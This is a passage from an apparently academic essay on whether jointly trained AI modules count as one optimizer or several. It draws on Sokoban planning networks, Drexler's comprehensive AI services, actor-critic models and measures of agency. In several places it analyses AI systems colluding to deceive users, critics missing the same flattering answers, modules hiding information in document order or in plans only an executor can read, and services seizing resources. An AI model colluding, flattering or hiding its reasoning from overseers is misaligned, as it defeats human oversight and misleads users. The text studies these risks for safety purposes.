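The results for random edits varied widely, but the trained edits worked better in every layer. This is good evidence that the plans affect what the network does. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker because it rests mainly on examples of plans changing in sensible ways. A network could drop a blocked route by following a learned rule about walls, without scoring the route against alternatives.

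The probes worked about equally well in all three layers. They could read each square's part of the plan from the activity at that square, and adding the activity of neighbouring squares helped very little. The plan was therefore spread over the board and repeated across layers.

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) had already found long plans in a network of the same design. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, they could predict the network's moves about 50 steps ahead from its internal plan. They also found that it sometimes moved in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute, and that training rewarded this behavior.

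Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting learned search*, then worked out part of the procedure from the network's parameters. The network has 96 channels, each a grid with one number per square. Some channels stand for a direction, so a high number in a "box down" channel means that the plan is to push a box down from that square. The network builds and selects routes in three ways:

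- It extends a route from one square to the next, forward from boxes and backward from targets, until the route meets a target or an obstacle.
- When a route hits an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and can erase it.
- Where two directions compete on the same square, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last step by deleting the connections between the "box down" and "box right" channels in a level with two equally good routes, and both routes stayed active. They also tested which channels hold the plan by removing the information that a group of channels had carried over from earlier steps. Doing this to the 59 channels that represent routes cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The number of channels alone doesn't explain the difference, because removing the information from 37 randomly chosen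 route channels still cut the share by 41.3%. The search was spread over many channels but not over the whole network. The account is incomplete because 21 channels have no clear interpretation.

### How much search, and how explicit an objective

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimizers exist and that this network is one. The case that the network searches is fairly strong, since it builds several routes, discards some and selects among the rest. It is less clear whether the network explicitly represents an objective.

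In MuZero, the plan and its score are separate numbers. The Sokoban network uses the same numbers for both, so a high number in the "box down" channel represents both the move and how strongly the network favours it. These numbers don't include everything the network appears to pursue. The training reward subtracts 0.1 for each step, and the network usually takes short routes, but Taufeeque and colleagues found that its route scores do not include length. Short routes win because the network extends every route at a limited speed, so the short ones tend to connect first. The researchers could use this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

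An auditor who read only the scores would therefore miss a preference that shows up in almost every level. On a strict reading of the criterion, the preference for short routes belongs to the behavioural objective, not the learned one. Although a defender could say the distinction is meant to separate such cases, the network acts on the preference as reliably as if it were written into the scores. Requiring an objective to be "explicitly represented" may therefore exclude part of what a safety check needs to find.

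The experiments with edited plans don't settle whether the network has an explicit objective either. The edits changed the route, but the network still solved the level. If the network had an explicit objective in the full sense, a researcher could edit that objective to make the same planning machinery search for a different result, such as boxes in the corners.

Requiring an objective as separate as MuZero's might exclude too much. One critic of the original definition argued that people wouldn't meet it, because presumably no part of the brain encodes an objective function for the rest to maximise. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as their main example of a mesa-optimizer produced by evolution, so they can't have meant to exclude humans.

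Loosening the requirement would classify some systems that few people would worry about as optimizers. Deep Q-networks (DQNs), a standard design in reinforcement learning, compute a score for each available action, and a line of code picks the action with the highest score. This is a search over a handful of options, much like a retriever ranking documents. One participant in the discussion who had worked on the original framework said they were confused about whether a DQN should count. Search depth provides no obvious cut-off. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero learned to play *Ms. Pacman* effectively with only six simulations per move during training, fewer than the number of available actions.

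Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that their real worry is a system that pushes towards a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search gives a system enough structure to do this, but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If coherence is what matters, then internal search is evidence of danger rather than its definition, and a module that does no internal search may still need an audit.

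### Counting a search that crosses modules

The Sokoban network's layers fit the definition of modules because they have their own parameters and pass outputs to one another, though engineers think of the network as one piece. Taufeeque and colleagues found that each of the three layers has its own version of the plan and its own scores. Counting each place where the network scores plans as an optimizer would give three. That seems wrong, because the layers revise one another's plans several times before each move and settle on a single action.

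A better rule is to count two selections as one search if the scores in each can change which option is chosen in the other. The layers of the Sokoban network pass this test. Whether the retriever and the writer pass depends on how the developer connects them.

Suppose the retriever passes its five top-ranked documents to the writer, which composes twenty drafts and releases the one with the highest confidence score. The retriever finishes before any draft exists, so no draft's score can change its choice, and under the rule there are two searches. Now suppose the writer can send the retriever back for other documents whenever its drafts score badly. A document is then kept only if it leads to a good draft, and the two modules carry out one search over combinations of documents and drafts. The retriever's ranking suggests which documents to try, as MuZero's prediction network suggests moves.

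A defender of the shared-loss view would object to the first count. If the developer trained the modules jointly, the retriever's ranking already reflects which documents led to well-rated answers, so it is adapted to the writer even without input from it. That is true, but the adaptation happened during training. If someone replaced the writer, the retriever would keep selecting documents that suited the old one. In the second arrangement, the new writer's scores would immediately affect which documents were kept. The two sides disagree about whether coordination fixed in training is enough to make one optimizer, or whether the parts must still respond to each other when the system runs.

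How easily an auditor could find a shared search depends on how the modules divide the work. In the Sokoban network, an auditor could find most of the plan by probing any one layer, because each layer holds its own version. In MuZero, testing the three networks separately would reveal an encoder, a simulator and a position evaluator. The auditor would see the search only by running the networks together with the code that connects them.

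## The view that AI services with bounded tasks stay separate

An auditor who tests modules one at a time needs a reason to expect that the whole system won't do things the parts never did. Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services (CAIS) offers one, because each service in it performs a task of limited scope and duration. The natural way to count optimizers in such a system is to count the bounded tasks, though Drexler does not address the question himself. The retriever finds documents and the writer composes answers, so they would count as two optimizers.

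He mainly argued against the assumption that any collection of highly capable AI systems will act as a single agent. Jointly trained modules were a side issue for him, and parts of his argument apply poorly to them.

### What a bounded task excludes

Drexler's standard example is a machine translation system whose only goal is to translate the sentence it is given. A more intelligent system would translate the sentence better, but with the same goal. It would gain nothing by acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown, although both would help an agent with almost any long-term goal. If developers also penalize the use of computing resources, training tends to remove abilities that the task does not need. He compares this to engineering a race car, which cannot carry a load of passengers.

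A task can be narrow without being bounded. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky's example of a machine whose goal is to play the best possible game of chess, and which converts all the resources it can reach into chess-playing machinery. A task's limits therefore have to cover time and resources as well as subject matter.

In an online discussion of CAIS, one critic asked what a service with a bounded objective would do if it found that it could perform its task better by seizing extra resources. A defender of the model accepted that the service would seize them, but hoped that a short time limit would prevent it from using large resources. If so, the safety of a bounded task depends partly on what the service can access before its time runs out, which isn't much for a retriever and a writer that have a few seconds and a fixed collection of documents.

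Drexler concedes that a whole system of services may tend towards self-preservation and acquiring resources even if no single service aims at them. People tend to keep useful software, for example, and competition drives improvements in hardware. He calls these tendencies tropisms, after the way plants grow towards light, and denies that they amount to a will, any more than an economy has one. They might still make the system an optimizer in the loose sense that includes a thermostat and its heater.

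### Why rational parts need not make a rational whole

One argument for treating a collection of services as a single agent starts from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. If an agent's choices meet certain consistency conditions, the agent chooses as if it were maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. Drexler accepts that each service may meet these conditions but points out that they are easy to meet. A system that acts only once meets them because it has no other choices to be inconsistent with, and a system that values all outcomes equally also meets them. It also doesn't follow that the collection maximizes anything, because there is no standard way to combine several agents' utilities into one.

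In game theory, rational agents can do badly as a group. Suppose two services each choose whether to cooperate. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if neither does, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Each service does better by refusing, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 1 instead of 3. A single agent that controlled both choices and wanted a high total would make both services cooperate.

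The example no longer works if the services share a reward. Suppose each receives the sum of the two payoffs, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one does and 2 if neither does. Each service then does better by cooperating. A reader of Drexler's later writing on the subject raised the general problem that some groups of agents are equivalent to a utility maximizer and others are not. The reader thought Drexler's argument would be stronger if he showed that AI services belong to the second kind. Jointly trained modules are the hardest case for him because their training gives them no conflicting payoffs, although they may still fail to coordinate if they have different information.

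Drexler has another objection, which does not depend on conflict. He argues that treating the collection of services as a single entity ignores a client's ability to choose between one service and its competitor. Joint training does not remove this kind of choice for the retriever and the writer, since an auditor can still send questions to the retriever and read the documents it returns. But access to the parts is weak evidence that they are separate optimizers. Researchers can also read the plan in each layer of the Sokoban network, even though the layers together produce a single action.

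### Collusion without negotiation

In Drexler's model, some AI systems can check the work of others. A familiar worry is that highly capable systems would collude to deceive their users, but Drexler argues that collusion is fragile and that designers can make it harder. Collusion is easiest when the actors are few, have similar histories and objectives, and make repeated decisions that all of them can observe. It is also easier when it can succeed without everyone's participation and when all the actors know that these conditions hold.

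Designers can have several systems propose answers and several others criticize them, give each system different information, and run each one as a fixed program with no memory of earlier questions. A deceptive answer then fails if even one critic exposes it.

Extra critics help only if they make different mistakes. If three critics each miss half of all misleading answers, and their misses are independent, all three miss the same misleading answer only one time in eight. But if a developer trains the critics together with the writer, using users' ratings of the answers that get through, the critics may all learn to pass whatever users enjoy reading. At worst, they miss exactly the same answers, so three critics catch no more than one would.

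Drexler also argues that fixed functions can't negotiate or adapt their behaviour to another agent's purpose. That is true of a frozen retriever and writer, but joint training can adapt them to each other beforehand. A retriever can come to favour flattering documents without any agreement with the writer, because the writer's use of those documents led to good ratings during training. "Collusion" may be the wrong word for this, since neither module need intend to deceive, but the user still gets the flattering answer.

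He considers a worst case in which isolated superintelligent systems infer one another's existence and try to cooperate in secret. He replies that such systems would also infer that others unlike themselves were acting as judges and competitors, and would conclude that deception was too risky. This reply works only if the judges and competitors are in fact different. He lists shared histories and objectives among the conditions that help collusion, so he would presumably advise training a critic separately from the system it checks.

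### Training inside one service and across several

End-to-end training adjusts a whole system according to the quality of its final output, without separate goals for the steps in between. Drexler considers it compatible with CAIS, mainly because he doubts that it suits very broad systems. It is hard to see what single objective would efficiently train one system both to drive a car and to hold a witty conversation. Training on one task also leaves gaps. Children often chase balls in playgrounds but rarely onto roads, so a driving system might do better with a separately trained model of human behaviour than with what it learns from driving alone. He therefore expects developers to use end-to-end training to build focused components and then combine them.

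That argument covers training inside a service. Drexler says little about training across services, where a developer takes two services that already work and trains them together on a single loss. He allows that components can be distinct yet "deeply integrated" in their algorithms and representations, and he lists end-to-end learning in structured systems as a topic for further research.

He argues that structure in AI systems comes from putting components together, not from dividing a unified whole. A developer who connects an existing retriever to an existing writer has built a structured system in this sense. But how the system began doesn't determine what later training will do to it. The retriever may keep its name and interface while its criteria for picking documents change.

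Joint training of the retriever and the writer happens inside one service or across two, depending on what we call a service. If the service is answering questions, the training happens inside it. The task is still bounded, since each question needs one answer, and Drexler's reasons for expecting the service to stay separate from others, such as a translation service, still apply. If we count one optimizer per bounded task, the retriever and the writer are then a single optimizer.

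Now suppose a legal search tool uses the same retriever. Retrieval is then a separate service, and joint training crosses its boundary. Ratings from people chatting with the writer affect which documents lawyers find, and tests run on the retriever before the training may no longer describe it. Under the rule, there are now two optimizers, even though the modules, the loss and the updates have not changed.

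One critic of CAIS objected that the notion of a service is fuzzy, which is a serious defect in a rule for counting optimizers. The count shouldn't change because the retriever gains a second user. But a service's boundary matters for safety, because it determines who relies on the retriever to keep behaving as it did in testing.

### Which premises survive a shared loss

Drexler's argument that AI services stay separate depends on several premises, and a shared loss affects some of them much more than others. The table shows how each premise applies to a retriever and a writer trained jointly on users' ratings.

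| Premise | Effect of the shared loss |
|---|---|
| Each task has a limited scope and duration | Still true of the pair, but the retriever's own task widens from relevance to whatever raises ratings |
| Services have different objectives, and some compete | False of the objectives used in training |
| Developers can build and test components separately | Weakened, because joint training can change a component after its test |
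| Services in use are fixed and cannot negotiate | Still true of frozen modules, which may have adapted to each other earlier |
| Diverse systems can check one another | Weakened for any checker trained on the same ratings |
| A reward in training is not a goal of the trained system | Unaffected |
| A component cannot pass on information it lacks | Unaffected |
| Clients can consult each service separately | Unaffected while each module keeps a usable interface |

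Drexler relies on the claim that training strips out whatever a task does not require, so widening the retriever's task changes what training removes. Suppose the retriever could learn which users are vain. If its loss measures only relevance, this knowledge doesn't help, and a penalty on computing resources will tend to remove it. Once the loss depends on users' ratings, the knowledge becomes useful and training favors keeping it. The pressure to remove unneeded knowledge remains, but it no longer maintains the boundary Drexler wanted.

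The same pressure can also keep the modules specialized. Drexler argues that a system trained with access to an efficient outside resource will not develop the same ability itself, as long as the developer penalizes duplication. Training would then do little to make the writer memorize facts that the retriever reliably supplies. Joint training might therefore leave the modules with clearly divided tasks while optimizing both for the rating, so an auditor could not infer from their different skills that they had different aims.

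Drexler distinguishes a reinforcement-learning algorithm, which uses rewards to adjust parameters, from the system it produces, which need not seek rewards. In his example, researchers trained one system on several Atari games with very different scoring. They could not simply add up the scores as if they measured a single kind of value, and had to keep adjusting them to provide a useful training signal. Reinforcement learning can also produce things that are plainly not agents, such as a mechanism that directs attention within a vision network.

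So the retriever and the writer don't necessarily share a goal just because they share a reward, though the distinction between reward and goal doesn't guarantee that their goals are separate. Drexler himself describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to maximize the flow of money into certain accounts. With internet access, it might manipulate the news or crash a power grid to profit from bets on falling prices.

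He also admits that there is "no bright line between agents and non-agents". He calls for two kinds of research into how to avoid unintended agent-like behaviour. One would help engineers design stable, reliable and transparent systems, and the other would study the characteristics of systems that could become agent-like. A loss shared across services seems an obvious characteristic to study, given what he writes about collusion.

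### Services that pass gradients to one another

Rohin Shah, in *Comprehensive AI Services as General Intelligence*, summarized Drexler's report for an online forum on AI alignment. In the discussion, a reader asked why services could not be differentiable with respect to one another, so that one could pass gradients back to another. The reader gave the example of a language model that supplies text representations to several other services, including a keyboard's auto-correction and a machine translator. It would make sense for these services to send their errors back so that the language model could improve.

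The arrangement has a simple mathematical form. Let θ be the parameters of the language model, and let φ₁ and φ₂ be those of the keyboard service and the translator. The total loss is

L = L₁(θ, φ₁) + L₂(θ, φ₂)

The keyboard's parameters, φ₁, appear only in L₁, so the gradient of L with respect to φ₁ equals the gradient of L₁. Training the keyboard service on its own errors alone therefore changes its parameters exactly as minimizing the total loss would. The same is true of the translator. If the language model is also trained to minimize the total, all three services descend the same function, so the view based on shared losses would count one optimizer, while counting by task gives three.

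The services can also affect one another through the shared representation. Suppose a change to θ lowers the translator's loss by 0.3 but raises the keyboard's by 0.1. Training favours the change because the total loss falls by 0.2. The keyboard's corrections get worse, although the developer has changed none of the keyboard's own parameters. A safety test of the keyboard from before the change would be out of date.

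The reader then considered services connected by steps that block gradients, such as a retriever's choice of document. A stochastic computation graph, a network of calculations in which some steps are random draws, can represent these and allows approximate gradients. The reader conjectured that any system of services that can be described this way is equivalent to some utility-maximizing agent once it is trained end-to-end, but doubted that most systems would have a useful description of this kind, particularly if services could create new services and attach them to the network.

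The conjecture goes further than the theorem that Kostas and colleagues proved for networks of coagents. The theorem describes the direction of training but not the resulting system, which may be stuck at a poor solution or run no search at all.

Shah broadly agreed with the reader that services could train one another, and said he rarely meant to draw a strict line between modular and integrated systems. He thought the main problem would be opacity, because the language model's representation would become more specialized to the services that used it and harder for people to interpret.

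How much this matters for the retriever and the writer depends on what passes between them. If the retriever sends ordinary documents, an auditor can read everything the writer receives, but the choice and order of the documents could still encode extra information. There are about 10¹⁵ ways to choose and order five documents from a collection of a thousand, enough to encode almost 50 bits. This is an upper limit, and it isn't evidence that training would use any of that capacity.

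If the retriever passes lists of numbers instead, the auditor can't read them directly. Drexler suggests testing whether a representation contains a particular kind of information by training another network to extract it. The method resembles the probes that Bush and colleagues used on the Sokoban network. The auditor must know what to look for, and Drexler restricts the method to representations that are not adversarially opaque.

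### Whether performance favours integration

Drexler's model would be of limited use if developers had strong commercial reasons to abandon it, as Shah expected. He predicted that modular systems would come first for any particular task, but that well-integrated ones would gradually replace them as computing power, data and model capacity grew. He still thought it reasonable to expect the integrated systems to specialize in bounded tasks rather than search broadly for long-term plans, though he worried that they might contain unintended optimizers.

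Richard Ngo, who had discussed the model with Drexler several times, published a response in January 2019 that described a dilemma. In his view, powerful services are hard to make safe individually, while weak ones are hard to combine into a system that can compete with a unified agent. Combining services for unfamiliar tasks would take a broad understanding of the world, and a service trained to do this might itself be dangerous. Ngo expected Drexler to reply that this service would also consist of bounded services. They would then disagree about how well such a system could compete.

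Drexler replied, in a response Shah posted with his permission, that integrated agents look simpler and more efficient than they are because theorists treat the machinery as a closed box and forget that someone has to build it. A participant in a related discussion gave a more practical reply, comparing a robot that uses a human-written physics simulator with one that learns its own physics inside a larger network. Engineers can inspect the data going into the simulator, and they have no reason to replace it until the learned version proves more reliable in tests.

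The evidence that integrating retrievers and writers improves performance is weak. In Lawton and colleagues' comparison, a developer who trained the modules separately to keep them testable would have lost very little answer quality. But the systems compared had only two modules, and separate training might reduce quality more in systems with many.

Language models are a greater problem for Drexler's original forecast. *Your Left Brain Doesn’t Trade With Your Right* argues that general frontier models are now the best at almost every task that AI does well, leaving little room for specialized ones. This is evidence for broad training, which is different from joint training, since a developer can use the same general model in two narrow roles without training the roles on a common loss.

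Four years after publishing his report, Drexler acknowledged that he had expected specialized systems to provide specialized services, but a single language model could now translate, summarize and write code. He thought this significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that general agents would be more complex to build than collections of services. But he pointed out that developers adapt general models to particular tasks through further training and prompts, so general ability can make specialization easier.

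A simpler exchange in the discussion of Shah's summary shows how joint training could matter even when every part is bounded. Shah described a plan maker that thinks for an hour and a plan executor that carries out the next step. He first claimed the combination would not pursue dangerous subgoals such as acquiring power. Another participant asked what would stop the plan maker from proposing a cure for cancer that involved human extinction. Shah withdrew the claim and suggested that the dangerous subgoals would belong to the plan rather than to the service that wrote it.

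He still saw a difference between this pair and a unified agent, because the whole system had not been trained end to end toward one goal. Joint training would remove that difference. If a developer trained the plan maker and the executor together on whether long projects succeeded, the main remaining safeguard would be that a person could read the plan before the executor acted on it. That safeguard would fail if training turned the plan into a code that only the executor could use.

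In his later writing, Drexler prefers the term "open agencies" for arrangements in which task-focused AI systems fill separate roles under fairly stable patterns of delegation. He argues that developing a powerful unitary agent is riskier and harder than developing an equally capable open agency. Developers can use training and prompting to make the systems in an open agency differ, and can decide whether to give them memory or let them communicate.

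This proposal is hardest to apply to an agency in which one language model is both the planner and the critic. The two roles have different tasks, so Drexler's model treats them as two services. But if they differ only in their prompts, they share every parameter and are one module used twice. They also share a training history, which is one of the conditions he thought would help collusion. A developer could test how much this matters by giving the same flawed plans to this critic and to one with a different training history, then comparing which flaws each misses.

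## The view that the count depends on the level of description

A fourth view is that we can correctly count either one optimizer or two, depending on how much detail we include in the description. In an actor-critic system, for example, the critic predicts how much reward each available action will bring, and the actor takes the action with the highest prediction. The critic's objective is to predict rewards accurately, whether they are high or low, while the actor's is to choose actions with high predictions, even if the reward doesn't follow. Together, though, they choose actions that bring a lot of reward, so a less detailed description can treat them as one optimizer.

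### Two agents in detail, one in outline

Kenton and colleagues model an actor-critic system that acts once. Its action A affects the state of the world, which determines the reward R. The critic produces a list Q with a predicted reward for each action, and the prediction for the chosen action is Y = Q(A). The actor's utility is Y, and the critic's is −(R − Y)², which is highest when the prediction matches the reward.

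Suppose the world ends up in a good state or a bad one. The reward is either 1 or 0, and the probability of a 1 is 0.9 in the good state and 0.2 in the bad state. The first action leads to the good state 50% of the time and the second 80%. An accurate critic predicts average rewards of 0.55 and 0.76, so the actor takes the second action. If an experimenter changes the world so that the second action leads to the good state only 30% of the time, the critic lowers its prediction for that action to 0.41 and the actor switches to the first action. But if the experimenter also holds the critic's predictions at their old values, the actor keeps taking the second action.

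The critic therefore responds to changes in the world, while the actor responds only to the critic. Because the two have different utilities, Kenton and colleagues' procedure treats them as two agents. The shared-loss view would also give a count of two. But Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram that leaves out the critic and shows a single agent choosing actions for the sake of the reward. They regard it as an accurate but less detailed description of the same system.

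As a safety check, researchers use these diagrams to work out what a system has an incentive to influence, and the choice of diagram can change the result. The AI researcher Paul Christiano pointed out that one could plausibly draw the system with the critic as its only agent. The standard analysis would then wrongly imply that the system isn't trying to influence the state or the reward. Drawing both agents avoids this mistake, but the standard analysis only works for diagrams with one agent. Applied to the actor and the critic separately, it finds no incentive to influence the state in either, although it does find one in the coarser diagram.

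### What makes a coarser description valid

Leaving out a part simplifies a description but can also make it false, and Kenton and colleagues did not explain why leaving out the critic was legitimate. Jørgensen and colleagues give a reason based on causal abstraction. A simple causal model is an abstraction of a detailed one if matching interventions produce the same results in both.

Their models contain ordinary variables, such as the action and the reward, and a mechanism for each variable, which is the rule by which it depends on its causes. An agent's policy is the mechanism of its decision. When an experimenter changes one mechanism, such as the effect of an action on the state, the agents' policies can change in response. To compare a detailed model with a coarse one, a researcher has to specify how they correspond:

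- An alignment matches each coarse variable with one or more detailed variables. No detailed variable can belong to two coarse ones, but some can belong to none.
- Value mappings translate the values of the variables. The retriever's documents and the writer's answer, for example, might together become the value of a single variable called "response".
- Intervention mappings translate changes in the detailed mechanisms into changes in the coarse ones.

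Write V for the detailed variables, V* for the coarse ones, τ for the translation of values and ω for the translation of interventions. The coarse model is an abstraction if

P(τ(V) after intervention y) = P(V* after intervention ω(y))

for every intervention y that the mappings cover, including no intervention at all. A researcher can intervene in the detailed model and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and run the coarse model, and the probabilities have to agree. If a model has several equilibria, the whole set of possible distributions has to match. The abstraction is strong if every intervention on the coarse mechanisms also has a counterpart in the detailed model.

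In the actor-critic case, the action, the state and the reward correspond to themselves, while the critic and the two utilities correspond to nothing. Let s₁ and s₂ be the probabilities that the first and second actions lead to the good state, and let g and b be the probabilities of a reward in the good and bad states. In the detailed model, the critic works out the expected reward of each action and the actor compares the two. In the coarse model, a single agent does both. Either way, the system takes the second action exactly when

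s₁g + (1 − s₁)b ≤ s₂g + (1 − s₂)b

Any change to the effects of the actions or to the reward rule therefore affects the choice in the same way in both models. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that the coarse model is a strong abstraction and that its decision-maker always chooses an action with the highest expected reward. The decision-maker is therefore an agent whose utility is the reward.

The proof assumes a critic that predicts perfectly and adapts to every change. If a real critic still predicted 0.76 for the second action after the world had changed, the actor would keep choosing it, whereas the coarse model implies an immediate switch. The one-agent description therefore fits the system better after it has finished learning than while it is still learning. Jørgensen and colleagues note that researchers can relax the definition to allow approximate abstractions, but think the right way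 to relax it depends on the application.

The coarse model also can't represent changes to the critic, because it has no variable for the critic. Someone who tampered with the critic's predictions could make the actor take either action, however little reward it brought, and the mappings don't cover this intervention. An auditor worried about tampering needs the two-agent description, even though the one-agent description is better for finding out whether the system will try to influence the world.

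The obvious coarse model of the retriever and the writer treats the documents and the answer as one decision made to improve the rating. This model would be valid if, after any change in users' tastes or in the collection, retraining the pair led to the same responses that a single agent would choose. A shared rating doesn't guarantee this. Jørgensen and colleagues give an example in which two agents with the same utility can settle on an outcome that a single agent would reject, so the coarse model isn't valid for them.

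### When the parts cannot add up to an agent

Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result that rules agents out. They call an agent non-trivial if its policy differs between at least two settings of the mechanisms around it. Suppose a coarse model is a strong abstraction of a detailed one. A decision in the coarse model can't belong to a non-trivial agent if two conditions hold:

- The detailed mechanisms behind the decision are fixed, whatever happens to the other mechanisms.
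- The coarse model keeps all the different inputs to the decision distinct.

Fixed parts respond to the same input in the same way, at least on average. If the translation doesn't merge different inputs, the same must be true of the coarse decision, so there is no change of policy to explain.

The retriever and the writer do not meet the first condition during joint training, because both policies change when users' tastes do. The theorem therefore can't rule out a collective agent during training, though this is not evidence that there is one.

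Once the developer freezes the parameters, the first condition holds and the outcome depends on the second. Two researchers could describe the pair whose writer shortens its answers after a user complains about length. One describes the pair as responding to whole conversations. The same conversation always leads to the same mix of answers, so the pair isn't a non-trivial agent. The other records only the latest question and the length of the answer. If users come to dislike long answers, more of them complain, and the share of short answers to a given question might rise from 10% to 80%. Under this description, the pair has changed its policy to suit its users. The theorem doesn't apply here because the description merges conversations that the writer treats differently.

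The two researchers agree about which answers users will get. They disagree only about whether to call the adjustment a fixed rule or a new policy, so the first researcher's description shouldn't reassure an auditor much.

Jørgensen and colleagues suggest that results of this kind could provide assurance about debate, a safety method in which AI systems argue against one another to help a judge find the truth. Debate could fail if the debaters pursued a shared goal. The theorem would apply to debaters whose training had stopped if the description kept every difference between the transcripts they read, but not to debaters still learning from a shared reward.

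### Countries as collective agents

Many groups presumably act somewhat like a single agent without matching one exactly. Jørgensen and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of 1,000 citizens divided among five countries, each of which votes on how much to pollute. A citizen's utility is

aq − bq² − dQ²

where q is the pollution from the citizen's own country and Q is the total from all five. The values of a, b and d differ from one citizen to another. An intervention such as a tax lowers a for some citizens, so they want less pollution. The researchers then work out the equilibrium of all the citizens' votes.

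The coarse model treats each country as one agent with the utility Aq − Bq² − DQ². This is highest when

q = A/(2B) − (D/B)Q

so a country's choice depends only on the ratios A/B and D/B. The researchers estimated D/B separately, then trained a neural network on 1,000 sampled interventions to translate changes in citizens' preferences into changes in A/B. They tested the predicted pollution levels on 500 new interventions. The baseline for comparison ignored the interventions and always predicted the level that would occur without any.

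| Voting rule | Error with countries as agents | Baseline error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves | 0.062 | 1.254 | 95.0% lower |
| Median | 0.142 | 1.248 | 88.6% lower |
| Random dictator | 5.077 | 4.645 | 9.3% higher |

Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting uses payments to give citizens a reason to report their preferences truthfully, then picks the level with the highest total utility for the country. The citizens' utilities add up to a function of the same form as the country's, so each country is exactly one agent by construction. The remaining error comes from how the researchers estimated the translation, not from imperfect agency.

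The result for median voting, where a country adopts the median of its citizens' votes, is more informative because it wasn't guaranteed. Treating the country as an agent still removed most of the error, so a group can behave much like one agent even if its decision rule doesn't maximize any obvious total.

Under the third rule, a citizen drawn at random decides for each country. In any one draw, the country acts exactly like an agent with that citizen's utility. The network has information about how the intervention affected every citizen, but not about which citizen was drawn, so it predicts the country's behavior poorly. Despite the poor predictions, the country is more like a series of different agents than like something with no agency.

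These results support the idea that collective agency comes in degrees, but the percentages are not a general scale of it, because they depend on the baseline, the form of the utility and the range of interventions. A better baseline would have made the improvement look smaller, even if the countries had behaved the same way.

The simulated citizens follow formulas, and only the network that predicts their choices learns, so the simulation doesn't test trained AI modules either. Jørgensen and colleagues also note that their models describe equilibria and not the learning process, in which several learners' strategies can cycle. A developer could still apply the method to the retriever and the writer by varying users' tastes, retraining the pair each time, and checking how well a single utility for the pair predicts its responses to new tastes.

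### Four choices behind a count

Several of these results depended on how a researcher chose to describe the system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on such choices. They start from an account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. An observer has to make a choice about each of these four conditions, and the four choices form a reference frame. The table applies these choices to the retriever and the writer.

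| Choice | How it can change the count |
|---|---|
| Where to draw the boundary | A boundary around each module gives two candidates, and a boundary around both gives one |
| Which causal variables to include | If the retriever's picks are left out, the writer may seem to be the only source of the answers |
| What counts as a meaningful goal | High ratings may be a goal of the pair, while relevance may describe the retriever almost as well |
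| Which changes count as adapting | A frozen writer adapts if different answers to different conversations count, but not if only changes in its policy do |

Abel and colleagues illustrate the boundary question with Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, who may treat it as part of the body or the surroundings. Similarly, a researcher could draw the boundary of a learning system around its whole neural network or only the last few layers, and this choice may change quantities such as the system's optimal policy. On goals, they point out that a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20° could count as having that temperature as its goal.

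On causal variables, the view relies on Kenton and colleagues, who give the example of a thermometer built from a blueprint. A researcher who records the blueprint, the thermometer and the accuracy of its readings will classify the blueprint as a decision made for the sake of accuracy. The thermometer becomes the decision if the researcher leaves out the blueprint, or the goal if the researcher leaves out the accuracy instead. All three descriptions are reasonable, and each contains one agent. So a change of variables can change what counts as a decision or a goal without changing the number of agents, though in the actor-critic case it changes the number too.

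Abel and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which is more than their argument supports. They have good reasons for thinking that a judgement about agency requires a choice of frame, but it doesn't follow that every frame is equally good. They describe their case as purely philosophical and give neither a mathematical definition of a frame nor a formal proof. They leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive or explanatory power as a possible criterion.

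Speed also depends on a frame of reference, but physicists can convert a speed measured in one frame into the speed in another. Abel and colleagues have no such conversion for agency. Causal abstraction provides one in some cases, because its mappings show how the one-agent description of the actor and the critic follows from the two-agent description. If no mapping passes the test, the one-agent description is wrong, at least for the interventions in question.

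### The intentional stance and measures of goals

The criterion of predictive power comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who distinguished three stances for explaining a system. The physical stance explains it by its physical properties, the design stance by how it is designed to work, and the intentional stance by its beliefs and desires. As Abel and colleagues describe Dennett's account, we should treat a system as an agent when that is the most useful way to understand it.

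Several researchers have tried to turn this idea into a measurement. Laurent Orseau and colleagues, for example, propose counting a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described more briefly in terms of an objective. Kenton and colleagues object that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, its behaviour is already too short to compress. The test also uses only what a system does, not what it would do in other circumstances, so it may count systems that are optimal by accident as agents.

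Matt MacDermott and colleagues later proposed a measure of how well we can predict a system's behaviour by assuming that it optimizes a particular utility. The score is lowest for random behaviour and highest for a system that always takes the uniquely best action. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, criticize this measure and conclude that no one can measure goal-directedness objectively.

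They argue that the same behaviour usually fits many goals. A mouse that runs towards some cheese may want that piece, any cheese, or just something to eat. A retriever trained on ratings could likewise be selecting for relevance, popularity or usefulness to the writer, and its choices in training may not show which. An observer can add detail to a description of a goal almost without limit.

Rajcic and Søgaard also consider systems with several agents. If two mice watch each other while looking for cheese, each one's best move may depend on the other's, and the computation needed to work out their strategies grows exponentially with the number of decisions. This makes it hard in practice to calculate the goals of a composite system with many interacting modules. Jørgensen and colleagues avoided some of this computation in their simulation by fitting a coarse model, but they still needed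 the detailed equilibria to train and test it.

Looking inside the system might avoid these problems, but two studies that looked inside networks had mixed results. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, then trained classifiers to tell from a network's parameters which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. The researchers take this as a sign that networks can implement the same goal in too many ways for a classifier to recognize it, though they accept that their choice of classifiers may explain the result. The test was also limited because it used raw parameters. Bush and colleagues had much more success with the Sokoban network, using probes that read plans from its activity as it played.

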